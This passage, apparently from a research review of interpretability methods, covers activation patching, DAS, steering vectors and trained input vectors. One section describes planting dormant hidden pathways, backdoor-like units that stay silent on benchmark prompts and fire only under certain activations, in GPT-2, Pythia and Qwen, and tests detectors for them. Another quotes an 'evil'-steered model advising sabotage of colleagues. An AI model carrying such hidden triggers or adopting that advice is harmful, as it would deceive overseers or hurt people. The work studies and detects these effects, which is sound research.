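| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches produce class A. The first does so only through unit 3, which stays at 0 for every natural activation. The second gives the hidden units exactly the values they have for the first natural A activation, so the rest of the network behaves as it does for that activation. Both patched activations are the same distance from the nearest natural one, about 0.87, so measuring that distance would not reveal which patch used the hidden pathway.

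As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The first patch then has a total of 0 and no longer produces class A, which they take as confirmation that its departure from natural activations caused its success. But the second patch moves to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and also fails, although it never used the hidden pathway. Both patches fail because the network doesn't assign this midpoint to class A, and the midpoint isn't a natural activation either.

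To show a delayed effect, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. With the first patched activation, the network answers A until the context number passes 0.75, and then answers C. With any natural activation, it would not answer C until the number passed 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend trying patches in several and reporting any departure from natural activations that later layers could respond to.

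### Training a patch to stay close

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent departures by adding a second term to the DAS loss, which they call the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. If a patch should leave the network representing a plural subject and the past tense, for example, the target h_CL is the average activation over natural inputs with both properties. For a patched activation ĥ,

CL loss = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

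The first part penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. A weight ε sets how much the two parts together count relative to the ordinary DAS loss.

With Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε lowered the EMD without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes defined by two variables, the researchers applied the loss only to the directions for those variables and dropped the ordinary DAS loss. The EMD along these directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

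The new loss also did better when training and testing used different groups of classes. Across 30 trained alignments, those with a larger EMD tended to have a lower IIA on the new classes, and EMD explained 73% of the variation in IIA. However, the alignments came from three losses, so EMD may partly reflect which loss was used.

The method has several limits. It needs natural inputs with the right combination of properties, and the language model's dataset contained so few that the researchers had to generate more. Its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural, like the midpoint in the four-number example. It also penalizes harmless and pernicious departures alike, and Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell them apart. They say that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't rule them out.

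### Pathways planted on purpose

A method for identifying patches that succeed for the right reason is hard to test, because in an ordinary language model nobody knows which ones do. Liu and Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are", not "is". In the gender task, it should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he", not "she".

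Each planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP layer at the last token, along a direction u:

a = max(0, uᵀx − b), where b = (highest uᵀx on any benchmark prompt) + δ

The margin δ is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of uᵀx across the prompts. If the highest value of uᵀx is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and the margin is 0.5, the threshold b is 4.5. The unit then outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers stay the same. A patch that raises uᵀx to 5.5 gives the unit an output of 1. Liu and Chen scaled the outputs so that passing the threshold by one standard deviation shifts the difference between the two answers' logits by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

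They planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch can trigger them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The others read directions in which natural activations barely vary, as in the construction by Makelov and colleagues. The outputs take one of four forms:

- Silent pathways use new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacking pathways push one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
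- Distributed pathways spread the push over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within the range it has on benchmark prompts, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

The first three are visible, meaning that at least one unit takes a value outside its natural range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they could run every intervention with and without them. They call a success "pathway-dominated" if the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the two answers, and "wrong-mechanism" if switching the pathways off reverses the answer.

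### Looking at the patch or looking downstream

Liu and Chen compared several ways of detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Some measure only the patched activation. One computes its distance to the nearest natural activation. Another, local-PCA distance, fits a flat surface through nearby natural activations and measures how far the patched one lies from it. Grant and colleagues' Algorithm 1 takes the part of the patched activation that lies off such a surface, adds it to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes.

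Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the later layers. For every MLP neuron after the patch, they record the range of values it takes at the last token in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range:

HPC = margin lost through the restriction ÷ typical margin on natural prompts

Suppose a patch gives "she" a lead of 4 logits, the restriction reduces this lead to 1, and the typical margin is 3. The HPC is then (4 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1. A harmless departure that has no effect on later layers scores 0.

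They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of average scores across the four models, counting only successful interventions.

| Detector | Gender, visible | Gender, in range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
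| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

Among successful interventions on the gender task, local-PCA distance and distance to the nearest natural activation both did worse than chance at identifying those that relied on a planted pathway, for every model and every kind of pathway. These successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen think this is because a planted unit can change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking change in activation, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Both distances identified pathway-dominated cases better than chance when failed interventions were included, but this doesn't help researchers who interpret only successful patches.

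This is a problem for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. The library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural average is above 2. This distance measures each direction in units of its natural spread. A flagged patch is labeled pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. A patch that works through the model's own mechanism can meet both conditions. The threshold also looks too low for long vectors. Under the bell-shaped distribution that the library fits, a natural activation of 768 numbers has a typical distance of about 28. In Liu and Chen's tests, the scores for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

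HPC does much better on visible pathways, but it was designed to find them. A silent unit's natural range is just 0, so HPC switches it off, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to label the successes. They treat the high scores as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test.

HPC is unreliable there because no single neuron leaves its range. A second version first moves each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted through nearby natural ones, which can also remove unusual combinations. It scored 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models, but 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen on the gender task. The smaller differences in these tables may also be unreliable, because some scores changed by as much as 0.21 when Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 setup on another graphics card.

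Unusual combinations also occur without planted pathways. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard measure of a component's effect in activation patching includes its interactions with other components. In the circuit for GPT-2's name task, patching can therefore overlook or exaggerate the role of a component whose importance depends on the state of others.

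### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

The planted pathways also let Liu and Chen see which route an optimizer prefers. They trained DAS on models that contained visible pathways and counted the pathway-dominated successes:

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

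The training loss rewards the right answer regardless of how it is produced, so DAS uses whatever route is easiest. The model's own signal is strong in the agreement task, and in GPT-2 the search mostly used that signal. In the larger models it used the planted pathways more often, even for agreement. The planted pathways' shares were much lower when the pathways were in-range, at 6–25% on the gender task.

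Even a direction trained on the unmodified model can trigger the pathways if the patch is too large. Liu and Chen took such directions and scaled the patch by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. On the gender task, visible pathways then dominated 39–63% of the successes in the Pythia models and 31–60% in Qwen.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS that excluded the direction found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations vary most. If the model's own signal lies in those directions, any success must come from somewhere else. On the gender task with visible pathways, the restricted search still succeeded on 8–26% of prompt pairs, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

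In GPT-2, Liu and Chen steered the search back to the natural mechanism by adding a penalty for pushing the later MLP activations away from the patterns seen in natural runs with the intended answer. On the gender task, the share of successes that were pathway-dominated fell from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The search could have used the natural mechanism all along, but without the penalty, little in its objective favored doing so.

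The penalty did not fix the restricted search. The search succeeded less often with the penalty, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still ran mainly through the visible pathways. When the natural route is closed off, the penalty makes false successes harder to find but can't produce genuine ones.

Liu and Chen chose how many units to plant, where to set the thresholds and how strongly each unit pushed the answer. Weaker units or higher thresholds would probably have lowered these percentages. The experiment shows that an optimizer will use a convenient hidden pathway if there is one. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such pathways or how often DAS misleads researchers in ordinary models.

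### Unmodified models

To look for such cases, Liu and Chen applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways, and added the name task for three of them. They counted successes with an HPC above 1, meaning unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, their share never exceeded 0.8%.

That is reassuring only about the kinds of activity HPC can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. HPC also restricts only MLP neurons at the last token and doesn't check attention, so the 0.8% is compatible with Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that much of DAS's excess runs through attention.

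Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the clean DAS direction and the most variable direction excluded, it succeeded on 24–33% of pairs, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The most likely explanation is that the model spreads the relevant signal over more directions than the search had to avoid, as Wu and colleagues argued in their reply to Makelov and colleagues. So success in a restricted search does not prove that there is a hidden pathway either.

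Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1 when the search had to avoid one of the most variable directions, and 47 of 155 when it had to avoid four. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. In all these cases, the patch was at the last token in layer 20 and drove normally active neurons outside their usual range. The patched activations were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural ones, by local-PCA distance, than those produced by whole-state patches at the same site.

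These cases look like successes through visible planted pathways, and I think they are the best evidence so far that the problem can occur in an ordinary model of this size. But the search succeeded on only 6% of agreement pairs, so the suspicious cases make up about 2% of all attempts. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the correct mechanism. Later layers can also react to the restriction itself, so HPC could overestimate how much the answer depended on unusual activity.

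### Keeping interventions near natural activations

Other researchers try to correct an intervention after choosing it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from examples, on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with an equal share of random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the general effect of the steering while losing details that don't occur in natural activations.

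The model learned the distribution fairly well. On the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets, the largest version's generated activations scored 0.53 against real ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Two sets of real activations scored 0.22 against each other, and sparse-autoencoder reconstructions scored 1.99.

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on steering towards positive sentiment, individual sparse-autoencoder features and personality traits. The correction generally gave a stronger effect at the same level of fluency. This matters because strong steering tends to damage the text, and the vectors in these experiments often had to be at least as long as the activation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes this damage with a factor that shrinks as steering moves activations further from their usual region.

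But better fluency doesn't show that the model reached its answer in the usual way. The correction checks only whether an activation looks natural at one layer, the kind of evidence that failed in Liu and Chen's tests. It also treats each token separately, so it can produce an activation that is typical in general but wrong for the surrounding sentence. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together and giving the diffusion model the original activation as a guide.

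A more specialized approach uses the shape that activations form for a particular concept. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie on a loop, in the order of the week. Ordinary steering from Monday to Thursday follows a straight line through the middle of the loop, and the model's answer jumps between days that aren't neighbours. Steering along the loop moves the answer through Tuesday and Wednesday.

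They ran the same comparison for months, letters and ages. When the steering followed the curve, the output probabilities stayed on average about 2.8 times closer to those of natural runs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for following the curve when steering a model towards a chosen distribution of outputs. Fitting such a curve normally requires knowing which activation belongs to which value of the concept, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curve from unlabelled activations.

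Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which is more relevant to optimized interventions. They chose a sequence of natural output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The search did not require these activations to follow the curve of natural activations, but they came much closer to that curve than a straight line did. The curve explained 47–78% of their variation, compared with 23–42% for straight lines.

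This suggests that an optimizer is less likely to leave the natural region when its target is a full set of natural output probabilities than when its target is the largest possible shift towards one answer. But the search could move only along the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, so it had little access to the nearly unused directions that dormant pathways rely on. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a natural target would keep an unrestricted search within the natural region.

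## Steered states that no prompt reproduces

The distances in the previous section compare changed activations with only a sample of natural ones, so some untested prompt might still produce the changed activations. Mishra and colleagues settle this for steering with a proof that covers every prompt. But the proof is about exact matches between activations, while most claims about steering are about behaviour.

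### Every prompt has its own activation

The proof builds on a result about unsteered models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the function from prompts to last-token activations is almost surely injective, meaning that it never gives the same activation for two different prompts. This is surprising because individual operations inside a transformer lose information. Normalization, for example, discards a vector's length.

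The proof has three steps:

1. Fix two different prompts and let the weights vary. The squared distance between the prompts' activations is then a function of the weights. It is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case, and such a setting always exists.
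3. Randomly chosen starting weights fall in a set with no volume with probability zero. Gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights but almost never flattens it completely, so training preserves the result.

Suppose a network had a single weight w, and two prompts gave the activations w² and 2w. These are equal only if w is 0 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range will be neither. Someone could still make two prompts give the same activation on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

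Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

If every prompt has its own activation, it should be possible to recover the prompt from its activations. The SipIt algorithm does this one token at a time, using the activations at all positions of one layer. If the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c" and the prompt is "a b", SipIt tries all three tokens in the first position, and only "a" gives the observed activation. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches at the second position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

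The proof assumes unlimited precision, but computers round numbers, which could in principle make two different activations identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no such collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models on large sets of prompts, even with activations rounded to 8 bits.

### Why steering misses every prompt

Suppose activations were single numbers and the only three prompts gave 1, 2 and 5. Steering the first prompt by v gives 1 + v, which equals another prompt's activation only if v is 1 or 4. If v is drawn at random from a continuous range, it misses both with probability 1. More prompts would add more exceptions, but the probability would stay the same even if the list of prompts were infinite.

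The first theorem of Mishra and colleagues generalizes this result. If the weights and the steering vector both come from continuous distributions, there is zero probability that the steered activation equals any prompt's activation at any token. The proof again uses a squared distance, now with the steering vector as an additional variable.

However, researchers don't usually pick steering vectors at random. They commonly subtract one average activation from another, so the vector depends on the same weights as the model's natural activations. The theorem would fail if each average came from only one prompt. In the example, subtracting the first prompt's activation from the third's gives 4, and adding 4 to the first prompt's activation gives 5, which is the third prompt's activation.

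The second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. It also assumes that prompts differ in length and that the prompts in a set never all have the same token at the same position. In many chat models, every prompt starts with the same marker, which violates the last condition if taken literally. The proof uses that condition only to exclude a few coincidences, so a weaker one would probably be enough.

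The third theorem covers vectors built to match a prompt's activation. Subtracting the original activation from the target activation gives such a vector, and whole-state patching makes this change at one site. But steering adds the same vector at every token. Suppose the activations at two successive tokens are 1 and 3 for the original prompt, and 5 and 4 for the target prompt. Adding 4 turns the 1 into 5, which matches the target, but it also turns the 3 into 7 instead of 4.

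With any steering vector, a steered run may match another prompt's activations at one token. To match at the next token too, the two prompts' unsteered activations would have to differ by exactly the same vector at both tokens, which has probability zero. This holds for every pair of prompts, so it also applies to steering vectors found by search.

### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues then looked for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One of their steering vectors, added at the middle layer, gives the model an "evil" persona. The Llama model's normal answer to a question about getting ahead quickly in a career is to set clear goals, develop strong skills and build a good network. With the vector added, its answer is to avoid wasting time on mediocre people and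 to sabotage anyone who stands in the way.

They ran SipIt on the activations from ten questions of this kind. It recovered the questions from the natural activations. With the steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every question because no token in the vocabulary came close enough to count as a match.

When Mishra and colleagues made SipIt accept the nearest token anyway, it usually recovered the original question, sometimes with small errors. Given the reconstructed question, the model went back to its ordinary advice. They take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in a way that another prompt can't reproduce.

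Part of this result comes from how the test works. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still finds the right token if the activation is off by less than half the smallest gap between the candidates' activations. If steering moves the activation by less than that, SipIt will always recover the original question, however the steering changes the model's behaviour.

SipIt also considers only prompts of the same length as the original. This excludes prompts that put an instruction before the question, which is a common way to give a model a persona.

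A second test used longer prompts and a vector for a different behaviour. The researchers placed up to 64 demonstrations of the steered behaviour before the question and measured how far the natural activations at the question and the answer were from the steered ones. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest without any demonstrations and grew as they added more. Yet with 32 or 64 demonstrations, the model often behaved as if it were steered. In the other two models, the distance also rose, but only slightly.

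Mishra and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and steering reach a similar result by different internal means. They may be right, but total distance is poor evidence for this. Suppose steering moves an activation from (0, 0) to (3, 0), while demonstrations move it to (3, 4). The demonstrations reproduce the entire steering shift and add a change of 4 in another direction, perhaps because of their topic or format. The distance from the steered activation still grows from 3 to 4. A better test would measure the shift along the steering vector separately and include a control with equally long but irrelevant text.

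In a smaller experiment, the Llama model was shown a steered answer and told to copy it. It did so word for word, but its activations at those tokens still didn't match the steered ones, so the same output can evidently come from different activations.

### Exact and approximate reachability

A proof that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation doesn't show that no prompt can produce the steered behaviour, since even steering too weak to change any answer yields activations that no prompt reproduces. A prompt produces the behaviour if its activation falls anywhere in the region of activations that lead to it. The set of prompts' activations has zero volume, but some of them may still lie in that region, and the proof doesn't establish whether any do.

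Counting prompts doesn't settle whether one can come close to a given steered activation either. The residual stream of Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 dimensions, so having a point within distance 0.5 of everywhere in a ball of radius 1 would take at least 2²⁰⁴⁸ points, or about 10⁶¹⁶. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives far too few ten-token prompts but enough 121-token prompts to reach that minimum. The activations these prompts produce are probably concentrated in a small part of the space. Researchers would have to measure how near they come to a given steered activation, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

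Steering can produce states that no prompt reproduces exactly, because a prompt can only supply one of a fixed list of tokens at each position. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. That result treats the blocks as functions on continuous values, so the input that produces a given output may not correspond to any prompt.

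### Prompting and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the two methods by their effect on a model's answers. They treat the model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior, the belief before any evidence. On this view, the log-odds of an answer that fits the concept are

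log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the starting point with no steering or examples. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and α makes each further example count for less.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero after 36 examples, making the two answers equally likely. A steering strength of 1 reduces this to 16 examples, and a strength of 2 reduces it to 4. Near these crossover points, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's usual answer.

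Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as narcissism, and up to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants using some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others, with a correlation of 0.98 between the predictions and the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to reach the crossover, with a correlation of 0.97.

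The result also holds in other models and in a task without personas. Three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, gave correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 for the answers. The correlation was 0.96 when Llama had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news.

The formula works only within a limited range of steering strengths. Beyond that range, the answers drift towards 50–50, even after many examples. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. The study tested only difference-of-averages vectors.

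Within these limits, the experiments are strong evidence that examples and steering can substitute for each other in their effect on such answers. The evidence that they change a belief in different ways is weaker. The formula adds the two terms, so the answers alone can't show whether steering changes a prior or acts like extra evidence. Very different activations could also produce the same probability of a "yes".

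Mishra and colleagues call the account a useful abstraction but object that steering and examples are not equivalent inside the model. The two findings don't conflict, because one is about average answers and the other is about exact activations. A prompt and a steering vector can make the same answer equally likely without producing the same activation.

### How closely the two can match inside a model

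A steered activation that matches no prompt can still have the same effect as a prompt on what later tokens read. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove this for a single attention head. A head's output is a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose one token has weight 1 and value 0, and the last token has weight 1 and value 2. Adding a prompt token with weight 2 and value 5 gives

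(1×0 + 1×2 + 2×5) ÷ 4 = 3

Steering can instead change the last token's weight to 3 and its value to 4, which gives (1×0 + 3×4) ÷ 4 = 3, so the one steered token has the effect of two. This result assumes that steering can change a token's weight independently of its value and that the other activations stay fixed. Zhu and Zhu don't show that a whole model would behave the same way.

Changing a prompt has some of the same effect as adding a vector. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with different instructions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?" They looked for the simplest operation that turns the activations under one instruction into those under the other. A fixed shift, together with rotation and uniform scaling, explained much of the change, but only maps that could also mix dimensions more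 freely came close to reproducing the arrangement of activations under the second instruction. A single steering vector therefore leaves out part of what a new instruction does.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) divides the distance between steered and prompted activations by the distance between unsteered and prompted ones. The resulting score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if steering brought the activations no closer. For a sycophantic persona in Llama-3.2-3B, methods that steer a single layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers. A mismatch at the layer where the vector is added may therefore shrink in later layers.

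They also found that a prompt changes some tokens' activations strongly and barely affects others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. So they trained a method that steers every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. From layer 10 onwards, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than activations from paraphrases of that prompt were. This is good evidence that steered activations can come very close to prompted ones. But they trained the steering to imitate a prompt, which is easier than finding a prompt that imitates a given steering vector.

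The study also compared how strongly steered and prompted answers expressed a persona. The table gives the scores on a scale up to 100, averaged over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength so that the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
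| Trained, every layer, strength set per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At equal coherence, prompts brought out these personas far better than the common kind of steering vector. This counts against Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that steering is a stronger form of control because it can reach activations that prompts cannot, since reaching more activations doesn't necessarily produce more useful behaviour.

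*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a smaller difference for personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering averaged 90.8 and prompting averaged 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

Persona vectors are a clear case because researchers make them from prompts, by instructing the model to show a trait or to suppress it and taking the difference between the average activations. Prompts could therefore produce the "evil" behaviour before anyone extracted the vector, even though no prompt exactly reproduces the steered activations. In terms of the three readings, the vector brings out something the model could already do.

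The theorems would hold whether or not a prompt could produce a given steered behaviour, so they cannot help decide whether such a prompt exists when nobody has yet found one. In security testing, an attack that succeeds with access to a model's internals does not show that the model has a weakness that prompts can exploit.

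## One trained vector that makes a model recite a long text

At each position, a prompt can only use embeddings from a fixed list of tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction for one position and trained a single input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens, or more than a thousand words. This makes it possible to measure how much information a trained vector can add to a model, rather than draw out of it.

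### Training the vector

1. The researchers put a random vector in front of the embeddings of the text's tokens.
2. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the vector and the correct tokens so far. This arrangement is known as teacher forcing.
3. The loss is the cross-entropy on the correct tokens.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the vector and nothing else. It stops when every prediction is right, or after 5,000 steps.

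Each text needs its own vector, which took between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes to train on one graphics card. The model then recites the text given only that vector. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes much the same method, in which the vector is the embedding of a new token.

Kuratov and colleagues used passages from Project Gutenberg books, which were probably in the models' training data. They also used fan fiction published after October 2024, which was too recent to be in that data, and sequences of random words from a list of 100,000. The table shows the longest texts, in tokens, that the models predicted with more than 99% accuracy.

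| Model | Books | New fan fiction | Random words | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The models did no better on the books than on the new fan fiction, so they were probably not relying on books they had memorized.

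### Counting the bits

The last two columns measure how much information about the text the vector gives the model. If a model assigns the next token a probability p, encoding that token takes log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Encoding the text then takes 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 bits. If a trained vector raises all three probabilities almost to 1, the total drops almost to 0, so the information gain is about 6 bits.

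Llama-3.1-8B recovered half as many tokens from random words as from books, but the trained vector removed nearly the same number of bits from both. Each random word needs more bits to encode, so fewer fit. Kuratov and colleagues found that a model recovers a text if the bits it needs to encode that text without the vector total less than a limit specific to the model. Above that limit, the vector removes about the same number of bits and leaves the rest. With a limit of 4,866 bits, a text that needs 6,000 would still need about 1,100 after training, and the model would make mistakes.

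*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found supporting evidence by extending the text one token at a time. Tokens with higher surprisal (lower probability) under the unmodified model generally took more training steps, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59 in four models.

The vector itself has room for far more. It consists of d numbers with b bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits, so the number of tokens it can specify is at most

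d × b ÷ log₂V

For Llama-3.1-8B this is 4,096 × 16 ÷ 17, or about 3,860 tokens. The vector holds 65,536 bits, and the gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of that. The vector takes more storage than the text, which is roughly 52,000 bits as plain characters. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that their method reduces the number of input positions.

An ordinary token in the same position can carry at most 17 bits, because there are only about 128,000 to choose from. If the model always continues with its most likely token, one-token prompts can produce at most that many different texts. The trained vector carries almost 290 times as many bits, so no ordinary token embedding could replace it for arbitrary texts.

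### Selecting and supplying

A vector could in principle make a model recite a text by selecting it. If the model had memorized a million texts, 20 bits would be enough to identify the right one.

The model is very unlikely to have stored the text already, because the words are random. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 200 words from a list of 100,000, and no model can have stored more than a tiny fraction of them. If training still works for sequences drawn at random, nearly every sequence must have a different vector, and distinguishing that many sequences takes about 3,300 bits. The model can't provide those bits, so they must come from the vector.

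The same count works for other interventions. It compares the number of bits needed to get the wanted output from the unmodified model with the number the vector can supply. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of one in a thousand, making it answer "Paris" takes about 10 bits. A vector that can supply thousands of bits could easily contain that answer, so success on a single fact is little evidence of what the model knew. If the output needs far more bits than the vector can supply, the model must have supplied the rest.

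This applies to small trained vectors that raise reasoning scores, which cannot contain the answers to problems not used in training. But the count does not rule out that a vector could supply a short rule for the model to apply to every new problem, since such a rule may take very few bits.

An earlier memorization test, in *ReFT* (2024), probably worked partly by selecting text the model had already learned. *ReFT* adapted models to new tasks with the subspace patch from DAS, but learned the new value along the chosen directions instead of copying it from a source prompt. With an edit of 4,097 trained numbers, LLaMA-1 7B reproduced at least 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but no more than 128 random tokens.

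With a vocabulary of 32,000, specifying 128 random tokens takes about 1,900 bits. If the edit could supply no more than that, the 2,048 tokens of *Alice* must have needed less than one bit each on average. That is very little for ordinary prose but plausible for a famous book that the model had largely memorized. Random tokens may also be harder to train on, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The new fan fiction used by Kuratov and colleagues is a much cleaner test.

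### What the vectors look like

One might hope to interpret a trained vector by looking up the token whose embedding is nearest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, had already shown that this can be badly misleading. They trained continuous prompts, which are short sequences of vectors placed before the input, to make GPT-2 Large classify texts. They also added a second term to the loss:

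loss = task loss + γ × squared distance to the embeddings of a chosen text

The chosen text was unrelated to the task, either an instruction for a different task or a random sentence. The researchers tried 62 such texts on five datasets. With γ = 0.01, the nearest words matched the chosen text almost completely, while accuracy fell by less than 2% on average. Accuracy at classifying movie reviews as positive or negative fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. In one case, the nearest words were a line of code that limits a number to a range, but the prompt sorted movie reviews into five grades about as well as an unrestricted prompt.

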